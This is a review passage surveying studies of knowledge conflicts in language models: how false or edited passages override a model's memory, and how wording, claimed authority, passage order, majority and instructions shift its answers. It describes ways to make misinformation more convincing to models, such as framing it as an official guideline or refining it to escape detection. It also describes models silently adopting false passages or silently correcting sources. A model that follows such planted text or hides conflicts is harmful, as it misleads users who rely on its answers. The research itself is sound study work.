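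GPT-4 followed the document less often when told to use reasonable judgment than when told to follow it strictly, and its confidence had more effect on whether it followed the document under the looser instruction. A test of plausibility's effect should therefore use the same instruction throughout and compare questions on which the model is about equally confident.

### Lies, later dates and namesakes

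The reason for a conflict may also affect whether a model accepts the passage. Su and colleagues gave 12 models a single passage containing misinformation, a claim about a future date, or a claim about a different person or thing with the same name. They used only questions that the models could answer correctly both without a passage and with a true one. The memorization ratio was below 50% for every model and every kind of conflict, and it was lowest for passages about a namesake.

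For Llama2-70B, the ratios were 9.45% with misinformation, 7.77% with future dates and 3.73% with namesakes. These figures probably come from the single-passage test. *CONFLICTBANK* presents them while discussing a test with two opposing passages, but it reports that all ratios in that test were above 50%.

Su and colleagues conclude that conflicts that seem reasonable confuse models more than outright factual errors do. A simpler explanation is that a model can accept a claim about the future or about a namesake without giving up what it remembers. The passages also differ in content, since only the future claims have added dates and only the namesakes have new descriptions. Adding a similar description to the misinformation passages would show whether the extra detail makes them more convincing.

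*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that context changes a model's answer more easily when the fact is static than when it changes over time or is open to dispute. This need not contradict the *CONFLICTBANK* result, because Su and colleagues added a future date to the claim regardless of the kind of fact. If the finding about static facts holds generally, tests that use capitals and book authors may overestimate how readily models accept passages about officeholders or contested questions.

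### A post, an article and a paper

Luo and colleagues compared their three formats and found little sign that a false claim is more convincing in a formal paper than in a social media post. Claude Sonnet 5 complied less often as the documents became more formal and detailed. The other four models complied with most requests in every format, though slightly less often for the encyclopedia-style article.

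The longer documents may have given Claude Sonnet 5 more to object to, and Luo and colleagues' review of 74 refusals is consistent with this. Concerns about clinical accuracy accounted for about 59.5% of the refusals, while doubts about the citations were secondary. But the review doesn't compare formats. Comparing a short formal notice with a long, chatty post that makes the same claim would help separate the effect of formality from that of length.

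As the documents became more formal, the models also less often made clear to users which statements came from the document and which came from their own knowledge.

### The same claim in 19 wordings

Single sentences make it easier to change the style without changing much else. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,458 false facts in 19 ways. The versions differed in certainty (London is "definitely" the capital of France, or "might be"), source (Wikipedia, a professor's belief or hearsay) and tone (formal, poetic or sarcastic).

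The researchers tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After each sentence, they asked whether London was the capital of France and whether Paris was. A model counted as following the sentence only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris, so that a tendency to say "no" to everything would not count as following it. Their measure, the context-following rate, is 1 minus the memorization ratio.

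Three kinds of wording ranked significantly higher than chance across the models: commands ("Don't forget that …"), emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Hedged claims ranked significantly lower. The paper's summary figure also lists formal wording as persuasive and reports of someone's belief as unpersuasive, but the main text mentions neither, perhaps because the evidence for them was weaker.

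The result for hedged claims is unsurprising, because "The capital of France might be London" doesn't rule out Paris, so a model that answers "Paris" has not necessarily rejected the claim. The commands may have worked because models learn to follow instructions. The example of an emotional appeal is also a command, since it tells the model to "just accept" the claim. Retrieved documents seldom give the reader such commands, so the finding about authority is probably the most relevant to them.

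### Who appears to be making the claim

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the content of a false medical claim from its apparent source, so the same claim can appear as an official guideline or as a person's own assertion. Its benchmark, MedMisBench, has 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 pairings of a misleading text with an answer option. Luo and colleagues report that this framing changed how often the false claims misled models.

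That agrees with the effect of citing an authority in single sentences. It also helps explain the results for formal documents. A paper's formal style only suggests authority, whereas "according to the official guideline" states it outright and adds few details that a model could reject.

A model has some reason to trust an official guideline more than an anonymous post, but anyone can write the words "official guideline", and a model that sees only the text can't check its source. Rarely accepting anonymous claims therefore gives a model little protection against someone willing to name a false source.

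### Relevance and human writing

All else being equal, a passage that directly addresses the question should influence a model more than one that is merely well written. According to Triedman and Shmatikov's *MILLSTONE* (2025), Wan and colleagues compared pieces of evidence in pairs for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) and found that relevance to the topic mattered most. Triedman and Shmatikov object that the study's questions were not neutral. A leading question could have influenced the answers along with the evidence.

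Generated passages could also succeed partly because they are more relevant to the question. A model that writes a passage to support an answer is likely to mention that answer close to the subject of the question, while a retrieved page may discuss many other things first. An experimenter could test this by comparing generated and human-written passages that address the question equally directly.

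*MILLSTONE* uses only human-written arguments, taken from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models neutral questions on 107 contentious issues, such as school uniforms and fighting in hockey, together with arguments for one or both sides. All the models changed their positions on many issues. All except Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to be swayed by the same arguments, which suggests that the effect depended partly on the arguments and not only on the model.

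Some arguments had the opposite effect. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only arguments against banning TikTok, its answers shifted by 12.2% in favour of a ban.

These results show that text can persuade a model even when no language model wrote it. They can't show whether generated text is more persuasive, because *MILLSTONE* has no generated arguments for comparison. Its questions are also matters of opinion, so a model has no correct answer to recall from memory and may reasonably change its position.

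### Falsehoods refined to escape detection

Most of the experiments so far use false text just as a model or an edit produced it, but Luo and colleagues describe one that deliberately improves the text. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues used several cooperating models to refine false evidence based on news articles. They produced versions at three levels of detectability and scored how much the tested models believed each one.

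The researchers decide in advance how hard each falsehood should be to detect, which is an advantage over rating plausibility afterwards. But a rewrite may change a passage's reasons, sources and tone all at once, so comparing the three levels can measure how vulnerable a model is to careful deception without showing which change made the difference.

### What researchers have managed to separate

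The effects of wording and claimed source are the easiest to interpret, because experimenters can vary the wording or the source while keeping the same false claim. Wording is a partial exception, since adding "might be" changes what a sentence asserts. The wording results also come from single sentences, so they may not predict how models treat whole documents.

There is good evidence that models resist very implausible claims more than moderate errors, since Luo and colleagues, Ming and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all found signs of this using different materials. However, none of the three fully separates plausibility from the strength of the model's memory or from how well the claim fits the rest of the text. Studies also haven't separated the effects of formality from those of length, or the effects of human or machine authorship from those of relevance.

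A tester could separate the effects of coherence and plausibility by varying them independently. Each version of a drug page would contain either a moderate or an absurd false dose, with the other figures either adjusted to match or left unchanged. If models rejected the absurd dose equally often whether or not the other figures matched, its implausibility would be enough to explain the rejection. If they accepted the moderate dose only when the other figures matched, coherence would matter too.

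## What happens when the evidence points both ways?

A search usually returns several documents, and some may support a model's memory while others contradict it. To test how models handle such conflicts, Xie and colleagues showed passages for both answers to the eight models from 2023 that had usually given up their memory answer after a single generated passage. The passage for the memory answer was the explanation the model had written when first asked the question. The passages appeared in random order, and the model again chose between the two answers and "Uncertain".

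For larger sets, the researchers added a human-written passage, usually from Wikipedia, that supported the correct answer, and generated more passages to balance the two sides. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA for four of the models.

| Passages supporting the memory answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of two | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
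| One of three | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% | 21.6% |
| One of two | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Two of four | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 62.9% |
| Two of three | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| Two of two | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 96.0% |

The models tended to side with the majority. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same with Llama2-7B when they varied the number of true and misleading passages. But GPT-4 gave its memory answer about as often as the context answer, even when two of the three passages contradicted the memory answer.

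With equal numbers of passages on each side, the ratio rose as the set grew. ChatGPT's went from 43.0% with one passage on each side to 63.3% with two, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that more supporting evidence makes a model rely more on its memory. However, when a model's memory was right, the larger set added a Wikipedia passage supporting it and a second invented passage contradicting it, so the kind of text changed along with the amount. On the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, ChatGPT's ratio hardly changed (50.0% and 48.9%), so the effect isn't general.

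### Position and model size

The order of the passages should make no difference, since it says nothing about which one is true. For two of the four models that Xie and colleagues tested in both orders, it made a very large one:

| Model | Memorization ratio, supporting passage first | Memorization ratio, contrary passage first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% |
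| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% |

Llama2-7B and PaLM2 favoured whichever passage came last, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the first. Llama2-7B's ratio of 58.4% in random order is roughly the average of its ratios in the two fixed orders, 33.3% and 82.8%, so the model was mostly choosing by position, not showing a mild preference for memory. Random order keeps position from favouring one side across a whole experiment, but it also hides how much position matters.

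Su and colleagues found position effects in *CONFLICTBANK* too. They gave 12 models one passage for the accepted answer and one against it. When the contrary passage came last, the memorization ratio was 56.44% for Llama2-7B and 38.97% for Llama2-70B. They conclude that larger models tend to favour the later passage.

When the order was random, every model had a ratio above 50%, but within each family the ratio fell as the models grew. In the Llama2 family, it fell by 5.12 points from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, and by another 6.37 points from 13 billion to 70 billion. In the 31-model test, by contrast, larger models generally gave more memory answers after a single false sentence. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B had identical ratios on PopQA when the model was given one passage for each answer.

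These results don't support a general rule about size. The *CONFLICTBANK* figures also include claims about future dates and namesakes, which don't strictly contradict memory. A larger model that accepts such a claim may have interpreted it more accurately.

### Popular subjects and irrelevant text

On PopQA, models kept their memory answer more often when the question was about a popular subject, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% for questions about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues suggest that models form stronger beliefs about such subjects because those subjects appear more often in the training data.

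Models gave their memory answers much less often when the text was irrelevant. The researchers gave them passages that a search program had ranked highly but that had nothing to do with the subject of the question. All the questions had passed the earlier checks for a firm memory. Yet when given only one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its memory answer just 9.8% of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time, while Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. With three irrelevant passages, ChatGPT gave its memory answer 5.9% of the time.

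ChatGPT's caution would make sense if it treated the task as answering from the supplied text, but Llama2-7B's behaviour is harder to defend. When passages for both answers were also present, irrelevant text had little effect on ChatGPT. Its share of memory answers was 46.7% with one irrelevant passage and 45.6% with three.

### Is this confirmation bias?

Xie and colleagues call the preference for passages that support the remembered answer "confirmation bias", a term from psychology for favouring evidence that agrees with existing beliefs. Su and colleagues and Jin and colleagues use the same label. But a reader who already knows something about a question should not treat both answers as equally likely, so a preference for the remembered answer isn't enough to show bias.

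Suppose an unbiased reader receives independent passages that are all equally reliable. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the remembered answer is correct:

odds after reading = odds before reading × L^(s − c)

Here s is the number of supporting passages and c the number of contrary ones. L measures reliability, as the number of times more likely a passage is to support an answer if that answer is true than if it is false. If the reader is 90% sure of the remembered answer, the odds before reading are 9 to 1. With L = 4, the results are:

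| Passages | Odds after reading | Probability that memory is right |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting, one contrary | 9 | 90% |
| One contrary | 9/4 = 2.25 | 69% |
| One supporting, two contrary | 9/4 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Two contrary | 9/16 = 0.56 | 36% |

This reader would keep the remembered answer in every case except the last. If it were equally sure about every question, its memorization ratio with one passage on each side would be 100%, even though it has no bias. By this standard, models switched from the remembered answer too easily after a single contrary passage.

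The calculation assumes that 90% confidence is justified, but it often wasn't. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right. The later checks may have changed that proportion, but a model with such a record would do better to rely on its memory only for subjects it usually gets right, and on the passages for others. The popularity effect may partly reflect this, if models are more often right about popular subjects.

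Two of the findings do differ from how an unbiased reader would behave. The position of a passage should not matter, and neither should going from one passage on each side to two. The second difference is less certain because the larger sets include Wikipedia text.

#### Is the model's own explanation a fair rival?

A model's explanation of its own answer adds nothing to what is already in the model's memory. A model that recognised the explanation as its own would give it no extra weight and would respond as if only the contrary passage were there. The tested models had no indication that they had written the explanation, so they could reasonably have treated it as an independent source.

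The checks also gave the supporting passage an advantage. Every supporting passage that remained had already led the model to give its memory answer once, while the contrary passage only had to pass the entailment model's check.

Models may also have favored the passage supporting their memory because its wording was familiar. ChatGPT wrote the contrary passages for all eight models, so only in its own test did both generated passages come from the same writer. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT also had the lowest ratio of the eight, 43.0%, so it chose the contrary passage more often than the supporting one. That is only one model, and it may differ from the others for many reasons.

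*CONFLICTBANK* largely removes the authorship problem, because Llama-3-70B wrote the passages on both sides. Ratios still exceeded 50%, so models can prefer the remembered answer even when they didn't write the passage supporting it. But Su and colleagues also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the supporting passage, which leaves the selection advantage in place. Because of this filter, the remembered answer was always the accepted one, so choosing it more than half the time was as much good judgment as bias.

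#### A bare answer works as well as an explanation

Xie and colleagues also shortened one passage at a time to a bare answer. ChatGPT accepted the contrary answer much less often when its passage was shortened, but shortening the passage for the memory answer made no real difference. ChatGPT chose the memory answer 42.7% of the time with the full explanation and 43.9% with the bare answer.

The researchers see this unequal treatment as further evidence of confirmation bias. We would also expect it if the model already had the reasons for its own answer. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need a paragraph about the city's history to believe it, but would want an explanation before accepting that the capital is Néma.

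#### When the memory is wrong

A preference for memory does the most harm when the memory is wrong. Jin and colleagues examined correct and incorrect memories separately and found that models preferred the passage that agreed with their memory in both cases. This could still be overconfidence rather than bias in weighing the evidence, since a model that can't distinguish its incorrect memories from its correct ones will favor passages that agree with either.

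In another test, Jin and colleagues gave models three passages that all contradicted the models' memory. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 18.14% when its memory was right and 50.69% when it was wrong. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate their ability. Of the other seven models, only Llama2-13B also had a higher ratio on that dataset when its memory was wrong than when it was right.

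The passages may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT generated the ones that contradicted a correct memory, while those that corrected a wrong memory came from Wikipedia, and a generated passage may state its claim more directly. Scoring could also matter, because some of the "wrong" memories may have been correct answers in a longer form. ChatGPT's closed-book answers exactly matched the reference only 25.77% of the time, but on average they contained 59.84% of its words.

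#### A clearer question

Su and colleagues reduced the preference for memory by adding the year to questions about future dates and a description of the subject to questions about namesakes. Llama-3-70B's memorization ratio fell from 67.52% to 8.31%.

If someone asks who runs a company without giving a date, the current chief executive is a sensible answer even when one passage names a successor in 2035. Once the question specifies 2035, only that passage answers it. The original preference for memory was therefore partly a reasonable response to a question that lacked a date.

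### Readers with a hundred passages

The sets so far contained only a few passages, but Chen and colleagues studied a reader that received 100. The reader, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, used a design called Fusion-in-Decoder, which processes each passage separately alongside the question, then draws on all of them as it writes the answer.

When the researchers edited every passage that contained the answer, this reader's memorization ratio was 3.6%, compared with 14.1% for a reader trained and tested with one passage. The difference came from training rather than the number of passages in the test, since a reader trained with 100 passages had a ratio of 1.5% even when tested with just one.

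The result changed when only some of the passages were edited. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for each Natural Questions item mentioned the original answer. After the researchers replaced it in a random half of those passages, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the replacement 25%. On TriviaQA, another question set, the figures were 59% and 15%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader used its memory to break the tie. Another possible explanation is that the unedited passages matched the question better, since they were ordinary, coherent text, while the edited ones contained leftover facts about the old answer.

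Their results for answers that had not appeared in the reader's fine-tuning data give this some support. On those questions, the memorization ratio was 0.45% when every passage was edited, so there was hardly any sign of memory. When half were edited, the ratio was 61.8%. The unedited passages must have made the difference, perhaps by reviving a weak memory from pretraining or just by being more coherent.

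#### A few passages decide

The passages that the search system ranked highest had more influence on the reader's reply. Editing a random quarter of the passages containing the answer changed the reply in about 8% of cases, while editing the highest-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%.

The researchers then kept the original answer only in the passages with the reader's highest internal attention scores and replaced it in all the others. With one passage left unedited, the reader gave the original answer 41.3% of the time and the replacement 33.1%. With three, the figures were 69.2% and 12.4%, even though the replacement appeared in many more passages. To predict the answer when there are so many passages, a tester therefore needs to know which side has the passages that best match the question, as well as how many each side has.

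#### Confidence doesn't reveal the conflict

On Natural Questions, a user could not have told from the reader model's confidence alone that its sources conflicted. The probability of the original answer fell in 48.2% of cases after the researchers edited a quarter of the relevant passages, and in 52.2% after they edited all of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model should decline to give a single answer when its passages support different ones. They trained a separate program to decide when the model should decline. After training on sets of passages in which only some had been edited, the program scored 98.6% on new sets of the same kind, but only 13.6% on AmbigQA and 28.6% on SituatedQA, where unedited passages supported different answers. It may have learned to recognise edited text instead of disagreement between passages.

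The 2023 models could decline to answer by choosing "Uncertain". When given one passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT did so 33.7% of the time on StrategyQA but only 0.6% of the time on PopQA, where the passages disagreed just as directly.

### When the model has already answered

The memory answer can enter the context through a supporting passage or through the model's own earlier reply in a conversation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether having already given that answer makes a false claim less effective. It used 450 PopQA questions and five models.

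The questions fell into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, Jeripity Venkata picked a random wrong answer of the right type and turned it into a single sentence. In the first condition, the model saw only that sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation began with the question and the model's closed-book answer. The next message was "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the same question. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence in the least and most viewed groups.

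| Model | Obscure subject, sentence alone | Obscure subject, after own answer | Well-known subject, sentence alone | Well-known subject, after own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 94.6% | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 84.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 64.4% | 94.0% | 43.4% |

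Newer models still accept a bare false sentence very readily when nothing contradicts it. An earlier answer made four of the five models more resistant, mainly on well-known subjects, but Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. DeepSeek V3's low figures suggest that it kept its memory answer more often than it did, because 25.5% of its replies in the second condition matched neither answer.

This resembles the result with bare answers in ChatGPT, where naming the memory answer worked as well as explaining it. Who appears to have given the answer may matter too. In a third condition, the user reminded the model of its answer ("You said …") in the same message as the false sentence. On well-known subjects, GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 91.3% of the time.

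Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's memory really competes with the document only after the model has stated its answer in its own turn. But only the two-turn version contained the words "New source disagrees", which point out the conflict and could by themselves make a model more careful. Adding these words to the first condition, without any earlier answer, would show how much they contribute.

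#### How much the preprint can support

The models often had no correct memory for the false sentence to contradict. Without any added text, they answered between 40% (DeepSeek V3) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata kept the questions they missed. "Well-known" refers to page views, so it doesn't guarantee that a model could answer from memory. Keeping these questions probably raised the rates at which models followed the false sentence, because a model that is guessing has little basis for rejecting a new claim.

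The preprint compares right and wrong memories in the "You said" condition. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference. So none of the five repeated the pattern Jin and colleagues found in ChatGPT, which kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

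Some of the random claims were absurd, such as one that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Jeripity Venkata noticed absurd claims among the sentences that Llama 4 Maverick had rejected. With all 60 of that model's rejections removed from the first condition, well-known subjects still produced more resistance in the two-turn version, but the effect was weaker.

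The preprint's tables are more reliable than its discussion. In the discussion, GPT-5.5 is reported to have followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time on well-known subjects after giving its own answer, but the table lists that figure for obscure subjects and 71.0% for well-known ones. Some citations are also wrong. The reference list includes the paper by Xie and colleagues twice, once under Augenstein's name with a different title, and the discussion treats the two entries as separate studies with contradictory findings.

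If a tester asks the closed-book question and then presents the counterfactual passage in the same conversation, the earlier answer is part of the context and can make the model less likely to follow the passage. The two questions need separate conversations unless the tester wants to measure the effect of an earlier answer.

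## Do models use the source the task calls for, and do they report the conflict?

Whether a model should follow a passage depends on what the user asks for. Sun and colleagues give the example of a village called Kodimunai. From memory, the model answers that the most common occupation there is fishing, but a passage says that many residents work in IT, medicine, engineering and other fields. If the user asks for a summary of the passage, the model should report those occupations. If the user asks what the model itself knows, it should answer "fishing". If the user wants both sources combined, it should give both answers and point out that they differ. A memorization ratio of 0 would therefore be perfect for the summary but a complete failure when the user wants the model's own knowledge.

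### One conflict, five tasks

Sun and colleagues turned each question into five tasks, so that the conflict stayed the same while the instructions changed.

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
| Context only | Answer from the passage and nothing else | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from its own belief | The memory answer |
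| Combined | Use its own knowledge together with a passage that may be unreliable | Both answers |
| Retrieval | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

The passages came in several versions. One agreed with the model's answer from memory. Another, the plausible contradiction, came from an existing dataset and supported a different acceptable answer. For the implausible contradiction, GPT-4o rewrote the text so that it clashed with common knowledge or logic. In one example, one source dates the US Navy's first use of the Whitehead torpedo to 1892 and another to 1894, while the implausible version gives 1752.

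The table shows the accuracy (%) of five open models on the two tasks that call for a single source.

| Model | Context only: passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict | Memory only: passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
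| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Every model was less accurate on both tasks when the passage contradicted its memory. Sun and colleagues conclude that models still use the other source when a task calls for only the passage or only memory. But accuracy doesn't show which wrong option a model chose, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the other source. OLMo2-13B was right only 25.9% of the time on the context-only task even when the passage agreed with its memory. Guessing among the four options would do about as well, so its results on that task show little about the effect of conflict.

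Contradictions did little harm on the extraction task. Mistral-7B scored 76.7 with an agreeing passage and 85.2 with an implausible one. Models could evidently find the relevant sentence in a passage even though they often failed to give the passage's answer.

In the paper's own figures, Qwen2.5-14B lost 45.8 points on the context-only task and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36.2. Both drops are larger than GPT-5.2's drop of about 31 points, which the paper describes as the largest of any model. GPT-5.2 did have the largest drop on the memory-only task, losing 17.4 points with an implausible contradiction and 55.5 with a plausible one.

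Part of that drop may come from the instructions, which told models to list every correct option. These questions have two acceptable answers, so a passage could lead a model to add the second to its response, and listing both earned no credit. This can't explain much of Qwen2.5-14B's drop, because giving partial credit raises its score with plausible contradictions only from 25.7 to 32.0. The paper gives no partial-credit score for GPT-5.2.

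#### Explanations help one task and harm the other

The researchers also had GPT-4o add an explanation of why the passage's answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the context-only task from 70.2% to 85.5% but lowered it on the memory-only task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Measuring only one of these tasks would therefore give a misleading picture of how explanations affect a model's answers.

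Adding an explanation makes a passage longer, so the researchers also repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition improved context-only answers about as much as an explanation did, or more, and interfered less when models were supposed to answer from memory.

Firmer instructions had mixed effects. Telling Mistral-7B that it "MUST" use only its own knowledge raised its accuracy on the memory-only task from 15.3% to 23.1% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction. The same forceful wording cut OLMo2-7B's average score across all tasks and passages from 44.5 to 30.8.

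Sun and colleagues report that the wording did not change the overall pattern, but Mistral-7B's context-only results with neutral wording were the reverse of those in the main experiment. It scored 44.8% when the passage agreed with its memory and 57.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Its results on the context-only task are therefore too unstable to support a conclusion.

#### Models almost never gave both answers

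The combined and retrieval tasks proved much harder than the paper's main scores suggest. Those scores use F1, which combines precision (how many of the chosen options are correct) with recall (how many of the correct options the model chose). If two options are correct and a model picks only one of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5:

F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A model can therefore get an F1 score of 67 out of 100 without ever reporting the conflict. On the combined task with plausible contradictions, the five open models had F1 scores between 31.5 and 62.7, but none chose exactly the two correct options more than 2.1% of the time. On the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-14B chose exactly the two correct options 10.2% of the time, and the other four models did so at most 1.3% of the time.

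The retrieval instructions allowed the models to include contradictory information in their answer, so they could give both answers. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7 on this task, but that score doesn't measure how often it gave both.

### Telling a model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata tested how instructions affect newer models, using 100 PopQA questions. Each question came with a one-sentence "document" making a false claim. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other told it to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

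When told to use only the document, all five models always gave its false answer rather than the answer from memory, excluding replies that gave neither. The table shows their results when told to use their own knowledge. The last column is calculated from the preprint's results for subjects of low, medium and high popularity.

| Model | Followed the false claim, as reported | Followed it, out of all 100 questions |
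|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 |

The two columns differ because the reported percentages appear to leave out replies that matched neither answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, six replies are 11.8% of the total only if about 51 of the 100 were counted, so nearly half must have matched neither answer. The preprint also states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its memory answer 92.4% of the time, but that is only about 61 of the 100 questions when the omitted replies are included.

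Even so, the instruction had a very large effect, and the effect was larger for the three closed models than for the two open-weight ones. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the closed models' training makes them better at following such instructions, but two open-weight models are too few to show a general difference between the two groups.

The subject's popularity also mattered. DeepSeek V3 followed the false claim on 76.5% of questions about the least viewed subjects and 39.4% of those about the most viewed. Some of its errors on obscure subjects may be due to missing knowledge rather than a failure to follow instructions.

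GPT-5.5 resisted the false claims in Jeripity Venkata's test far better than GPT-5.2 resisted the plausible contradictions in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata used random wrong answers in single sentences, while Sun and colleagues used passages supporting answers that were also acceptable. The warning about errors may also have helped GPT-5.5. Testing each prompt with both kinds of passage would show how much of the gap comes from the warning.

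### Reasoning from a premise that contradicts memory

Some tasks require a model to set aside one remembered fact while using another. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to accept the premise that Paris is in Italy but still remember that the tower is in Paris. A model that relied only on memory would answer "France", and the question alone isn't enough because it doesn't include the tower's location.

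GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes and effects, where guessing would be right half the time. For each question, the model had to assume that one event caused another, and then answer a question about a possible consequence. When the assumption agreed with common knowledge, accuracy was 90% or higher. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to 50%, even for GPT-5 and even when GPT-4o reasoned step by step.

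Some of these errors may be disagreements about what follows from the premise. In one example, the model must assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then decide whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but a reader could object that heavy rain harms them. The standard prompt also invited models to go beyond the given context, which could encourage them to use the knowledge they were supposed to set aside. Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 may do better.

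Yamin and colleagues describe two opposite failures. A model can ignore the counterfactual premise and answer from memory, or it can apply the premise where it isn't relevant. A model makes the second mistake if it answers "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada.

#### Fine-tuning teaches a shortcut

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added new information, but hardly helped when the premise contradicted common knowledge. To find out why, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an invented network of entities and relations. These models had not been trained to be truthful or safe, so such training could not explain any tendency to reject false premises.

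The small models first learned to combine two stored relations, such as Eiffel Tower to Paris and Paris to France. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. The premise changed the first relation in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat whichever entity appeared in the premise. This worked perfectly when the premise changed the second relation, because the repeated entity was always the answer. It failed when the premise was irrelevant. Although a third of the training examples were of this kind, accuracy on them never became high, so the models did not reliably learn when to ignore the premise.

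Forgetting during further training doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same models reached 100% accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned them to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary questions. Models whose original training included false-premise questions reached close to 100% accuracy on all three types of question. So a model of this design can learn to override its memory selectively, but fine-tuning it after the original training did not teach it to.

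The small models relied too much on the premise, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly had trouble with premises that contradicted what they had learned in training. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models' training for factual accuracy explains the difference. They did not test this directly, and the commercial models also differ from the small ones in size, data and the language they process.

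### When a correct statement is the wrong output

Even a correct memory can cause harm when the task is to reproduce a source. Researchers call it "harmful factuality" when a model silently corrects such a source. One model in the data-to-text experiment did this when it replaced the supplied date of a battle with the true one.

The resulting sentence dates the battle correctly but misreports the source. An editor checking a document for mistakes would see no sign of the wrong date, and a historian quoting a mistaken chronicle would misquote it. Both would have had what they needed if the model had kept the supplied date and noted that it was wrong. Reporting the conflict therefore matters whether the model follows the supplied text or its memory.

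### Following a passage without mentioning the conflict

In their multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues asked each model to write a justification of two to four sentences before giving its answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the justification explicitly identified a conflict between the passage's main claim and what the tested model knew. Only about a third of the justifications did. GPT-5.4 identified the conflict most often, well ahead of the other four models.

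A model that adopts the passage's false answer may give it with no sign of disagreement (silent adoption) or point out the disagreement and give it anyway (flagged adoption). Silent adoption was more common. Flagged adoption was most noticeable in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

Luo and colleagues regard flagged adoption as a failure to resolve a conflict that the model has detected. It is less dangerous than silent adoption for users who read the justification, because they have a reason to check the answer, but the two are equivalent for a program that extracts only the final letter.

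In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the memory answer. Flagging the conflict may make a model less likely to follow the passage, or the model may choose the memory answer first and then flag the conflict to explain why it rejected the passage.

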